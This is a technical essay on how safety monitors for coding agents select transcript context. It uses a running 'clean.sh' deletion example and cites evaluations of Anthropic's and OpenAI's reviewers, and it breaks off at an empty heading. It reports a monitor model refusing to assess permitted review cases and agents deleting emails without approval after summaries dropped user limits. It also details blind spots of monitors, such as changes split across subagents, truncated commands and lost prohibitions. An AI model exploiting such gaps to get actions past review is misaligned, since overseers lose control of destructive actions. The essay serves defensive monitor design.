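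Anthropic therefore runs the monitor on the task before the subagent starts, while the monitor can still identify the task as the agent's choice and compare it with what the user said. The monitor can block the delegation. While the subagent works, the monitor applies the same rules to its actions as in the main session.

Another check happens when the subagent finishes, because a harmless task can go wrong if the subagent reads planted instructions along the way. Before the main agent reads the subagent's final report, the monitor reviews all of the subagent's actions and, in the current version, the report itself. If the monitor finds a problem, the harness adds a security warning to the top of the report and still delivers it. The warning can stop the main agent from acting on a bad result, but it comes too late to prevent the subagent's own actions.

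Suppose the main agent in the `clean.sh` case edits `build.env` at step 3 and later tells a subagent to "tidy up the build server". At the first check, the monitor sees the edit and the user's exception for releases, but there is no command yet to compare them with. When the subagent proposes `./clean.sh`, the monitor sees the command, but the edit is in the main agent's transcript, and the exception may be only there too if the main agent didn't repeat it. The last check comes after the deletion. A filter that works on a single transcript can't follow this dependence between transcripts. A designer could guard against this by copying the original user's messages into the subagent's view, labeled as the user's, along with any settings the main agent has changed.

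### State that the harness adds

Since March, Anthropic has been giving the monitor some of the missing state directly. This was mainly prompted by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mostly by adding context: the repository's current git status, whether a repository is public, and rules on where secrets and confidential data may go.

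Git tracks versions of a project's files, and some of its commands, such as `git reset --hard`, erase work that nobody has saved as a version. The command looks the same whether there is a week of unsaved work or none. Claude Code now runs `git status` itself before such a command and shows the monitor whether any unsaved work exists. Because the harness chooses what to check and when, a hostile file has much less opportunity to influence the monitor than it would through an ordinary tool result.

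The same upload can be routine in a private repository and a leak in a public one. In August, Anthropic described the monitor as checking whether the destination is public, private or trusted. But according to Anthropic's configuration guide, the monitor assumes a repository is private unless its host and name suggest otherwise or the monitor can read evidence that it is public. If the agent checks whether the repository is public, the monitor doesn't see the result, because it is a tool result.

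After these changes, Apollo tested the monitor again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The monitor caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over all the attacks, including the ones Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic added rules and state together, so part of the improvement may come from the new rules. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for the new version, so some of the improvement could come from the monitor blocking more actions in general. The attacks were deliberately malicious, and Anthropic cautions that 7% isn't the miss rate on ordinary work.

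None of these additions would show the monitor what is inside `clean.sh`. In a similar case, Anthropic now has the monitor block a forced recursive delete, such as `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"`, if its target is a variable that isn't set anywhere in the monitor's view. The agent can then repeat the command with the actual path written out, which puts the missing value in a tool call, where the filter keeps it. The rule as written doesn't apply to `./clean.sh`, because the variable is inside the script and not in the command. A hook could cover this case by searching the project after each change to a settings file and noting which scripts use the changed value. At step 3, the monitor would then see a note that `clean.sh` deletes whatever `BUILD_DIR` names.

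The monitor also trusts only the remotes (named destinations for uploads) that existed when the session started. If the agent adds one or points an existing name at a new address, the monitor treats the destination as external. This guards against renaming steps that a thin slice would omit.

The view has also dropped calls that only look something up, such as file reads and searches, and added `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for the project. A user's limits, such as the order not to touch releases, still reach the monitor only as messages. If the harness shortens a long conversation and removes the message, the monitor loses the limit. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to set a deny rule, which the harness enforces without calling the monitor.

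Anthropic's description of the view covers requests that Claude Code itself sends to the monitor. It may not hold in the many sessions where Anthropic's servers now review actions as part of the agent's own model requests. Anthropic's changelog (2026) records a further change on 6 November. In some sessions, including those with usage reporting switched off, Claude Code now asks the user or refuses the action when the server can't check it, instead of falling back on its built-in monitor. Where the built-in monitor still runs, its default model is now Claude Sonnet 5, so the error rates from March are for an older model as well as an older view.

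### Tests of the whole system

Anthropic tested auto mode against human reviewers before making it the default. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic reports that the testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed level.

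The study is strong evidence that people approving commands one after another are poor monitors, although the testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about the damage. It provides little evidence about the filter because it didn't compare different views. The danger was plain from the command, so a monitor that saw only the command might have done just as well. A command like `./clean.sh` wouldn't have qualified as clearly dangerous. The rate stayed level in long sessions, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show that the monitor would notice when a command depends on something forty steps back.

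Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own settings and may have used them for different kinds of work.

Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test planted instructions, using 72 attack scenarios run ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Dropping tool results should help here, since the monitor can't follow instructions it isn't shown. But auto mode also scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them, so the test measured both defences together. Even with all checks off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average,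 which would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720. At that rate, zero successes wouldn't be very surprising even if auto mode had no effect.

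## Keeping what fits a token budget

A view can grow without limit even after the filter drops whole categories of message. In the `clean.sh` case, the tool calls without their results came to about 1,000 tokens, but a session with thousands of calls would need far more. A view that keeps tool results, as OpenAI's does and Anthropic's doesn't, becomes too long sooner. A token budget caps the length, so the filter needs a rule for choosing what to include. The rules that take little compute select entries by their position, type, wording or similarity to the action. These rules don't trace dependences, so each is safe only if an action's causes are where the rule assumes they will be.

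### Cheap rules at step 41

The simplest rule is to keep the last ten entries. If each step counts as one entry, the monitor gets steps 31 to 40 along with the proposed command. Those steps are nine test runs and the lock-file check, about 15,000 tokens in total. The monitor doesn't see step 3 or the user's request, so it has no information that the releases were off limits. The window would have to hold 38 entries to reach step 3 and all 40 to reach the request.

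A recency filter is safe only if the action doesn't depend on anything set before the window began. This assumption is risky for settings, permissions and links, which persist until something changes them. One advantage of recency is that an unbroken window containing an old value also contains every later recorded change to it, so the monitor can't receive step 2 without step 3.

Separate budgets for each type of message stop long logs from pushing out what the user wrote. If user messages get 2,000 tokens and tool calls and results get 10,000, each filled from the newest entry back, the user's request is still included at step 41. But five or six logs use up the tool budget, so step 3 is still missing. The assumption is now that newer entries matter more than older ones of the same type.

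A keyword filter looks for words associated with danger. A search for deletion commands such as `rm` and `rmdir` finds nothing in step 41, because the deletion is inside the script, or in step 3, which only changes a path. But it may well find dozens of matches in the logs if the tests remove temporary files.

Searching for names works better. If the filter adds the script's text to the view and then searches the transcript for the script's variables, it finds steps 2 and 3 through `BUILD_DIR`. This follows a data dependence by matching names, so it fails on aliases such as links. It can also miss the lock-file check, which may not share any words with the script.

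A similarity filter ranks earlier entries by how closely their text resembles the proposed action. It turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) and compares two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. In the simplest version, each possible word has a coordinate, which is 1 if the text contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. For texts with word sets $A$ and $B$, the cosine is then

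$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}}.$$

Suppose the filter describes the action with the five words "delete old build output BUILD_DIR". The line from step 2, `BUILD_DIR=/srv/build`, shares two of its three words with that description, so it scores $2/\sqrt{15} \approx 0.52$. The line from step 3, `BUILD_DIR=/srv/releases`, shares only one and scores 0.26. With room for only one of these lines, the filter would keep the outdated value, which is the view that made the deletion look reasonable. Most similarity filters use embeddings, vectors that a neural network computes to reflect meaning. Their scores would be different, but they would still measure resemblance, which doesn't show which value overwrote the other.

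### How Codex Auto-review fills its view

Auto-review, the reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, combines recency with budgets for each type of message. When the agent asks to do something outside its sandbox, Auto-review receives the exact request and a compact transcript. According to OpenAI's documentation, the transcript typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. It leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning.

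The code is public. OpenAI introduced the reviewer in March 2026 under the name "guardian", in a change called *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*. The original filter worked like this:

1. Shorten any message over 2,000 tokens, and any tool call or result over 1,000, by cutting out the middle. Put a marker there with the approximate number of missing tokens.
2. Keep every user message, up to a total of 10,000 tokens.
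3. Go through the other entries from newest to oldest and keep at most 40. The agent's messages share the user's 10,000 tokens, while tool calls and results have 10,000 of their own.
4. If an entry doesn't fit, skip it and try the next older one.

Cutting out the middle of a result is safe only if the part that matters is near the beginning or the end. This is often true of a test log, which tends to end with a list of failures, but the entry that matters in a directory listing could be anywhere.

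Suppose every log has average length, every test command takes 20 tokens and the agent wrote no messages. At step 41, if we ignore the few tokens that label each entry, the filter keeps the user's request, the lock-file check and the last nine test runs, with each log cut to 1,000 tokens. The tenth log doesn't fit, but short commands still do, so the filter adds the commands from twenty more runs and stops at step 11 with 40 entries. The view is about 9,700 tokens, 17 times the 570 that were enough to recognise the danger, and it doesn't contain step 3.

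Skipping entries also loses the advantage of an unbroken window. For example, a long recent edit to a settings file may not fit while a short, older read of the same file does, so the reviewer would see only the outdated value.

All of this matters only if the command reaches the reviewer. If the sandbox already lets the agent write to `/srv`, the script runs without review.

### What the April results measure

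Trębacz and colleagues published results for Auto-review on 30 April 2026, with GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting as the reviewer.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox | 99.1% approved |
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% denied |
| Synthetic prompt injections: remote code execution, stolen secrets and external uploads | 99.3% denied |
| Synthetic prompt injections, all categories | 90.2% denied |
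| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% of runs with at least one denial |

Prompt injections are planted instructions. The overeager cases involved unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations, and the reviewer missed 9.7% of them.

The first row comes from requests that OpenAI staff had approved, so it suggests a false alarm rate of about 0.9%. But people approve some bad requests, so some of the denials may have been correct. In exchange for some false alarms, Codex sessions stopped for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

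The 99.3% figure excludes the categories closest to the `clean.sh` case, destructive deletions and data tampering. Including them lowers the rate to 90.2%. If they made up half of the cases, the reviewer would have caught only about 81% of the cases in those categories. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. That's plausible, but it also means that some of the test cases were not clearly dangerous, so neither figure cleanly measures how often the reviewer misses dangerous actions.

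OpenAI doesn't present the reviewer as a guarantee. People and automated attackers found cases where they could mislead it into approving commands, and it never sees what the agent does inside the sandbox. The results also come from only one way of building the reviewer's view, so they can't show whether it would have done better with more or different text.

### When the whole transcript disappeared

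The original filter replaced the entire transcript with a one-line placeholder if the user's messages alone exceeded 10,000 tokens. Each message was capped in length, but six long ones, such as pasted error logs, were enough to exceed the limit. A hundred messages of just over 100 tokens each would also have exceeded it.

OpenAI removed this exception on 7 April 2026. The description of the repair, in a copy of the code headed OpenAI's *Codex CLI (Rust Implementation)* (2026), illustrates it with an agent that wants network access. These are the two views:

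| Part of the view | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 1, from the user | Missing | Find out why uploads to `example.com` fail, and retry if needed |
| Entry 8, from the user | Missing | Try again with network access if the request looks correct |
| Entry 9, tool call | Missing | `curl -X POST https://example.com/upload` |
| Entry 10, tool result | Missing | The sandbox blocked outbound network access |
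| Note on omissions | Transcript omitted because of its size | Some entries omitted |
| Proposed action | Connect to `example.com` on port 443 | The same |

Network requests were affected most because the proposed action contains only an address and a port. A proposed shell command would have shown the reviewer the command itself, but the command that explains this connection was only in the transcript. The reviewer was instructed to identify what data would leave the machine before rating a network action as high risk, and it couldn't do that with the placeholder. After the repair, it can see that the command goes to the upload address, that no file is attached, and that the user asked for the retry.

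OpenAI had set separate budgets so that conversation and tool evidence couldn't crowd each other out. But under the exception, too many user messages also removed all the tool evidence, even when the tool budget was barely used. The reviewer's input did at least show that something was missing. A cautious reviewer would probably have denied many of these requests, causing false alarms, while an incautious one would have approved connections it had no information about.

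Even with this repair, the filter has to drop or shorten some of the user's messages if they exceed their budget, and one of those could be the instruction not to touch releases. A designer could guard against this by having the harness copy each prohibition, when the user states it, into a short list with its own space in the view. Picking out the prohibitions requires judgment, so if the filter has to drop a user message that nobody has checked for them, it's safer to ask the user.

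### Sending only what is new

In mid-March, OpenAI began to reuse one reviewer session for all approvals, mainly to keep the prompt cache working. The harness cleared the session's history before each review so that earlier verdicts couldn't influence later ones, according to the commit message in *Charley Cunningham*, Navigara's profile of the engineer who wrote the change.

A later change, *Add guardian follow-up reminder (#15262)*, took the opposite approach and let the reviewer see its earlier verdicts, with an instruction to use them "as context, not binding precedent". If the user approves a rejected action after learning the concrete risks, the reviewer should treat the action as authorised. Without the earlier verdict, the reviewer couldn't apply this rule because it wouldn't know that the action had been rejected or what the user had learned from the rejection. But one mistaken approval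 may make the next one more likely.

In April, OpenAI announced in its release notes that follow-up reviews would receive only the entries added since the previous review. Vaughan adds in *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* that the harness sends the complete transcript again if Codex has rolled back the agent's history or compacted it (shortened it to save space).

This saves tokens, but it also changes what the reviewer knows. Suppose the agent in the `clean.sh` case asks to download a package at step 8. The first view easily has room for the edit at step 3, and later reviews add to the same session, so the reviewer should still have that edit when the agent reaches step 41. If the first request comes at step 41, the filter has to fit forty steps into one view and drops the edit. Whether the reviewer sees the edit then depends on when the agent last happened to need permission,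 which has nothing to do with the deletion. Compaction can lose the edit even after an early review, because the harness has to rebuild the view from what is left.

### Letting the reviewer look things up

Auto-review can make up for a poor selection with its read-only checks. At step 41, it could open `clean.sh` and then `build.env`, two short files that would be more useful to it than nine test logs, and find that the script would delete `/srv/releases`. The filter always keeps a user history this short, so the reviewer would also know that releases were off limits.

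In reviews of finished code, this kind of access helps. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe earlier reviewers that received only the changed lines, perhaps with a little surrounding text. This was the fastest method, but it often missed how a change interacted with the rest of the project. When they gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Because they added both abilities together, the gain may not be due to reading alone. A code reviewer also has more time than Auto-review, which keeps an agent waiting.

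The main weakness is that the reviewer has to decide to look, and OpenAI reports that it rarely does. That may be reasonable, since nearly all the requests it sees are harmless, but what matters is how often it looks when the answer would change its verdict. If it opened the script in one out of ten cases like `clean.sh`, it could prevent at most a tenth of the losses. The view at step 41 gives it little reason to open the script, because it shows a request for a cleanup, a careful check for a lock file and a command with a fitting name.

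Investigating also takes time. The reviewer has to read the script before it can identify `build.env` as relevant, so it can't run the two checks at once. At the 3.75 seconds per step that Chen and colleagues measured for an agent, the two checks would add about 7.5 seconds. The March version of the reviewer had 90 seconds in total, after which the harness denied the action, so a slow investigation could block harmless work. Codex now reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove an action unsafe.

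The harness can read both files in a few milliseconds, before the review starts. It makes sense for the harness to fetch any files that ordinary code can predict the reviewer will need, such as a local script named in the command and the settings files that the script loads. The reviewer can then request anything else. For a few kinds of action, the designer can also require that the reviewer be shown the relevant file or open it. For example, the harness could reject an approval for a local script unless the view included the script's full text or the reviewer had opened the file.

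### Reserving space for causes

A budget works better if the filter fills it in order of need. Let $B$ be the budget, $a$ the length of the proposed action, and $c$ the length of its direct causes: the files it will read, the steps that set the values it uses, and the user's messages that allow or forbid it. The filter includes the action and its direct causes first, then uses the remaining $B - a - c$ tokens for recent history.

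Out of a budget of 2,000 tokens, `./clean.sh` takes 20 and its causes (the script, step 3 and the user's request) take 550, leaving 1,430. The lock-file check takes another 100, and no log of average length fits in the remaining 1,330, so the view ends up at 670 tokens plus a marker for what is missing. OpenAI has since taken a similar approach for at least one kind of evidence. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a change for 18 November that reserves part of the reviewer's budget for selected results of code the agent has run.

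OpenAI's filter marks the gap inside a shortened entry and adds a note if it has dropped entries. It also keeps the original numbering, so a reviewer that sees entry 8 directly after entry 1 can tell that entries 2 to 7 are missing. The March version always described the missing entries as "earlier" ones, although skipping could also leave gaps among recent entries. The note in the repaired view avoids this mistake. A better marker for steps 4 to 39 would also include what the omitted steps changed: "36 test runs, 59,480 tokens, no recorded change to `build.env`". The reviewer then has a reason to trust the value from step 3, provided the harness's record is complete.

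The instructions in *Add guardian approval MVP* sensibly require the reviewer not to assume that missing text was harmless, and to be more cautious when context is missing. But these instructions are a weak safeguard when the missing text is part of the action itself. In that version, the filter also cut any text field in the proposed action to about 1,000 tokens. If an agent proposed a 3,000-token command, the reviewer would see only the beginning and the end but could approve all of it.

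When $a + c > B$, the filter should therefore leave the action and its causes uncut, and the harness should block the action or pass it to a person. This would interrupt people more often. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the agent stopped to ask the user only three times. If the required material exceeded the budget in 2% of the 720 reviews, that would add about 14 questions. Repeating those 14 reviews with a larger budget before asking anyone would avoid most of these questions, and the extra text would cost very little across 10,000 actions.

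## Replacing the transcript with a summary

A summary is usually far shorter than the original transcript, but it replaces the original wording, which a filter that selects text would keep. Selection can only leave something out, while a summary can also change the meaning of what it keeps. For example, "looked for a lock file and found none" can become "confirmed that nothing is using the directory". Paraphrases are also harder to check. The harness can confirm that a selected line is genuine by searching the transcript for it, but it can't do this for a paraphrase.

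### Slices that rewrite the program

Slicing has a version that allows rewriting. Harman and Danicic (1997), in *Amorphous program slicing*, dropped Weiser's requirement that a slice consist of statements from the original program. An amorphous slice can be any simpler program that agrees with the original on the slicing criterion. Harman, Binkley and Danicic (2003), in a later paper also called *Amorphous program slicing*, measure simplicity by $N(P)$, the number of nodes in the control flow graph of $P$. A program $S$ is then an amorphous slice of $P$ on $(i, V)$ if

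$$N(S) \le N(P) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Proj}_{(i,V)}(T_S) = \mathrm{Proj}_{(i,V)}(T_P)$$

for every starting state from which both programs finish, where $T_S$ and $T_P$ are their traces. The second condition is essentially Weiser's.

One of their examples, slightly simplified here, should find the largest and the average of twenty numbers:

```
1  total = a[0]
2  largest = a[0]
3  for i = 1 to 19:
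4      if a[i] > largest: largest = a[i]
5      total = a[i]
6  average = total / 20
```

An ordinary slice on `average` drops lines 2 and 4 and keeps the loop. The amorphous slice is `average = a[19] / 20`, which makes the bug easy to see. Line 5 replaces the total instead of adding to it, so only the last number affects the result.

A rewrite of the `clean.sh` session could be just as clear. The edit, the script and the command together delete the same files as `rm -rf /srv/releases`, so a monitor that read this line wouldn't have to work out how the edit and the script are connected.

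Harman and colleagues' slicer alternates between taking an ordinary slice and applying transformations that preserve meaning, such as replacing a variable with its known value, until neither changes the program. Each step preserves the original program's behavior at the slicing criterion, so the final result does too. A language model writing a summary can also rephrase, but nothing proves that its summary agrees with the transcript. It could also mistakenly write `rm -rf /srv/build`, which is as short and clear as the correct command.

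Harman and colleagues also slice on a property that the program doesn't store, namely whether it stays within the bounds of its arrays. They add a variable called `safe` and update it before every array access. The amorphous slice on `safe` is a small program that computes only this property, and their experiment suggests that it helps programmers check array bounds. Monitor designers have tried something similar by having one language model write a short record about a chosen question and another judge the record.

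### A ledger for a second model to judge

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, call this record a ledger. Their transcripts come from a benchmark task in which an agent reads a user's emails to find out how much she owes her friends, and then pays them. They put four kinds of error into these runs:

| Error type | What the user wanted | What the agent did |
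|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | A payment to `jake.thompson` | Paid `jake.thompsom` |
| Tracking | A payment to the logistics lead, who is Jake according to a file | Paid Olivia |
| Structuring | No transfer of $9,500 | Made three transfers of $3,100, with harmless messages in between |
| Constraints | Payments for the resort only | Spent $500 from the dining budget |

Yang and colleagues padded the runs with extra email and file searches to produce six length ranges, from under 10,000 to over 50,000 tokens. They placed the error at the beginning, middle or end, and made 20 transcripts for each combination of length and position. They also made a harmless version of each transcript.

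The baseline monitor read the whole finished transcript and gave it a suspicion score from 1 to 5. In the ledger method, a first model read the whole transcript and filled in a short form, and a second model scored the run from the form alone. Yang and colleagues tested both designs with seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation. Their main measure is the suspicion gap,

$$\Delta = \mu_{\text{malicious}} - \mu_{\text{benign}},$$

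the average score of the transcripts with an error minus the average score of their harmless counterparts. The largest possible gap is 4, and a gap of 0 means that the average scores don't separate the two groups at all.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the baseline's gap shrank as transcripts grew and was close to zero above 50,000 tokens. Some baseline monitors gave harmless runs higher scores than harmful ones once transcripts passed 30,000 tokens, which Yang and colleagues call paranoia. With the ledger, Sonnet 4.5's gap stayed above 1.5 for most error types even in the longest transcripts. Constraint errors were the only type on which all seven models improved with the ledger. Claude Haiku 3.5, the weakest model, gained little on the harder error types.

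The gap is an average, so it doesn't determine the miss rate. If a monitor gave a score of 5 to 37.5% of the harmful runs and 1 to every other run, the gap would be 1.5 and the monitor would miss 62.5% of the harmful runs.

### What produced the improvement

Besides shortening the text, the ledger method had the advantage of more specific instructions. Yang and colleagues wrote a separate extraction prompt for each error type, telling the first model what to check, such as whether the agent had respected the user's restriction. The baseline prompt gave only a general instruction to look for suspicious behavior, and it stated that actions without explicit authorisation are not suspicious. The baseline did poorly on tracking and constraint errors at every length, which suggests that long transcripts weren't its main problem there. Xu's experiment with two-line exchanges had already shown how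 much a specific instruction can help. A fairer comparison would give the same specific question to one model that reads the whole transcript and judges it directly.

The first stage also does much of the judging. Three of the four extraction prompts require a PASS or FAIL verdict along with the facts, and the second model's instructions associate a PASS with the lowest score and a FAIL with the two highest.

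The exception is the structuring prompt, which calls for only a category, a count and a list of recipients and amounts. With this prompt, the second model sometimes failed to recognise the pattern as harmful. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the neutral wording. Another likely reason is that the form has no field for the transfer limit, and without it three payments of $3,100 look ordinary.

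Neutral wording did avoid refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a baseline monitor, refused to assess 80% to 100% of the structuring cases, depending on length, apparently because it treated the task as a request to help with money laundering. The extraction prompt presented the same work as log parsing. It also described the transcript as synthetic, which would be false in a deployed system.

The padding also limits how far the result generalizes. It made up more than half of the longest transcripts for three error types but only about 6% for structuring. The extra searches are also easier to ignore than a real session, in which any test run might have changed a setting. Newer models may need less help with 50,000 tokens. The study supports asking specific questions about a transcript, but it doesn't establish whether rewriting the answers for a second model helps.

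### The first model still reads everything

The first stage has to read the whole transcript, like any filter that runs on a language model. The method therefore can't save money on input if both stages use the same model and each ledger is used for only one review.

In the forty-step session, reading the cached transcript at every step cost $0.83 on Claude Fable 5.2. Writing a 500-token ledger each time adds $0.80, and having the second model read it adds $0.16, for a total of $1.79. Writing four ledgers per review, one for each error type, raises the total to about $5.40, assuming the transcript comes before the instructions in each prompt so that the four extraction calls can share a cache.

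A cheaper first model, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, would cut the cost of reading the transcript to about two cents, but reading a long transcript is the hardest part of the job, and the weaker model would be doing it. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that a model summarising a 96,000-token history attends to it poorly and writes short, inconsistent summaries.

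The first model can also build the ledger as the session runs, reading each new step once and adding an entry that every later review reuses. For the 400-step session, reading each step once on Fable 5.2 costs $4.80, writing 50 tokens per step costs $0.80, and rereading the cached ledger at every review costs about $1.00. The total is about $6.60, compared with about $30 for showing the monitor the full transcript at every review. But like any filter that decides about each step on arrival, the first model can't predict which details a later action will depend on.

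### Summaries made from summaries

When Anthropic launched computer use, which lets Claude operate a computer, in October 2024, it used a layered version of this method to monitor it. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explain in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025) that a single request to click a button could be part of a website test or of a click farm that defrauds advertisers. Telling the two apart requires looking at many interactions, which combined are too long for a model to read at once.

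A model first summarizes each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens covering the user's intent and any real-world results. In a second pass, a model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user, and writes a report that describes the overall pattern, assigns a level of harm, and cites representative interactions. The prompt also includes an instruction to report obvious harms outside the listed categories, which led the system to flag attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

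Anthropic's staff compared first-level summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. These figures include summaries rated "Mostly", which could have minor deficiencies. A missing directory name would be minor to someone looking for a click farm, so the 98% figure is weak evidence that a summary would keep the path that makes a deletion dangerous.

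If a report pointed to a violation, the reviewer read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. This can expose false alarms, but it misses harm in accounts whose reports looked harmless. The design is reasonable for choosing which accounts people should examine, because the originals remain available and no agent is waiting for a decision. A monitor that reviews actions before they run and receives only a summary usually can't check the originals.

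Anthropic still uses the method to monitor for misuse that appears only in aggregate, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude*. Other researchers have applied it within a single agent run. In *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026), the first layer of one monitor receives the user's request and an excerpt of the run, then writes a summary with a suspicion score. Later layers merge the summaries and give a new score.

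Splitting the run keeps each input short, but it can separate a cause from its effect. In the `clean.sh` session, the edit to `build.env` is in the first excerpt and the deletion command is in the last, so the model summarising each excerpt would see only one of them and would probably give it a low score. A later layer could connect the two only if the first summary kept the path. The merging prompt in that study contains the earlier summaries but not the user's request, so a summary would also have to include the order to leave releases alone.

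### What summaries lose and what they invent

Summaries often drop such orders. Most of the evidence comes from compaction, in which a model replaces an agent's own history with a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions. The summaries that immediately followed lost 6.2% of the constraints on what to build but 36.8% of those on what to leave alone.

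Repeated summarising loses more information. In another test by Salle and colleagues, the task came with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, although the prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Each summary drew on the one before it, so a lost rule could not be recovered. They suggest that the model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a prohibition. A summariser that works for a monitor has a different purpose and might do better, but asking it to keep constraints may not be enough.

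The consequences can resemble the `clean.sh` case. In an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and not to act until told to. The agent complied at first. The summary then omitted the condition and described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam. When the user asked the agent to continue, the agent deleted ten emails without approval.

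Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found that agents working from shortened histories never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but broke it 38% of the time when the summary had dropped it. When Chen paired different summarisers and agents, violations depended mostly on which model wrote the summary. Cutting the summary's limit from 300 words to 15 lowered the rule survival rate from 88% to 23%. Keeping the rule outside the summary, which took about 47 tokens, brought violations back to zero.

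Summaries also gain material that was never in the history. Min and Chen (*Prune the Summary, Not the History*, 2026) checked whether 26,881 summary entries were supported by the tool results or the previous summary. Only 3.4% of the entries listing exact identifiers, such as names and numbers, lacked support, compared with 67.7% of the entries on work still to do. Their automatic judge was biased towards marking entries as unsupported, so the true percentages may be lower.

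These additions caused failures. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent made its mistake by following a specific summary entry, and only 4 of those entries had support. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for. The summary described this as sending the film list, and the agent sent every title.

A monitor could make the same mistake if a summary described `./clean.sh` as "removing old build output". That is the agent's apparent purpose, but no tool result confirms that the script does it.

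### Two ledgers for `clean.sh`

The following ledger would probably lead a monitor to approve the deletion:

| Steps | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1 | User asked for a cleanup of old build output |
| 2–3 | Agent updated build settings to fix a packaging test |
| 4–39 | Agent ran tests |
| 40 | Agent confirmed that the directory is not in use |
| 41 | Agent will run the cleanup script |

"Updated build settings" is true, but it omits the path on which the verdict depends. The first entry omits the user's exception, and the entry for step 40 overstates what a missing lock file proves. A better ledger keeps these details:

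| Entry | Source |
|---|---|
| User's request, copied in full, including the order not to touch releases | Step 1 |
| Agent changed `BUILD_DIR` in `build.env`; old value `/srv/build`, new value `/srv/releases` | Steps 2 and 3 |
| 36 test runs; no recorded change to `build.env` | Harness's file record, steps 4–39 |
| Agent looked for a lock file; none found | Step 40 |
| `clean.sh` deletes the directory that `BUILD_DIR` names | Script text, read at step 41 |
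| Proposed command: `./clean.sh` | Step 41 |

The second ledger takes about 200 tokens, while the authorisation slice with the original text takes 670. On Fable 5.2, reading 470 fewer tokens saves about 0.4 cents, but writing the 200-token ledger costs 0.8 cents. Once a filter has found the right steps, showing them unchanged is cheaper and safer than summarising them.

Evidence from coding agents also favors leaving text out over summarizing it. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared summaries with a rule that replaced all but the most recent tool results with a placeholder. Agents solved about as many tasks with the rule as with summaries, and the rule cost less in four of five model set-ups. But the study measured completed tasks, and a dropped result could matter more to a monitor than to an agent that can read the file again.

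### Rules for a faithful summary

Summaries make most sense for long sessions, where even the relevant steps may not fit in a view. The summariser should copy paths, amounts, recipients and prohibitions exactly, because a later comparison could depend on them. For example, a summary of the payment with the misspelled recipient in Yang and colleagues' test could naturally read "Paid Jake Thompson", which would remove the only evidence of the error.

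Prohibitions are best not summarised. The harness can copy the user's messages into the view unchanged, as Chen did with the rules, and in the `clean.sh` case this takes 50 tokens. As with a token budget, the proposed action should stay uncut. Amounts should appear next to any limit that applies to them, so that the judge can compare the two.

Every entry also needs a link to the original step. Similarly, because amorphous slicing rewrites lines, the slicer must return a pointer to the place in the new program that corresponds to the criterion. An entry's link shouldn't lead to an earlier summary. Min and Chen improved the agents' reliability by removing entries that have no source, but their check accepts the previous summary as a source. An error that passes the check once can therefore serve as its own source the next time.

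With links in place, the harness can check that every copied path or amount occurs in the cited step. This catches an invented path but not two swapped paths, because both paths in "changed from `/srv/releases` to `/srv/build`" occur in the step even if their order is wrong. For simple events, such as an edit to a settings file, ordinary code can fill in the old and new values directly from the tool call and the file, so a model can't swap them.

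When an action can't be undone, the harness can also follow the links itself and add the original text behind every entry that mentions a file the action will use. For `clean.sh`, that would bring back the 200 tokens of step 3. A step with no entry has no link to follow, so the ledger should account for every step, even if one entry covers a range of steps, as with the test runs.

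## Selecting steps by recorded dependence

The better ledger for `clean.sh` relied on the harness's list of the files each command had changed. If the harness also records what each command read, a filter can start from the proposed action and follow dependences backwards, instead of guessing a step's relevance from its age, type or wording. The search is simple, and the harder part is making the record complete enough to justify leaving anything out.

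### An algorithm for building the view

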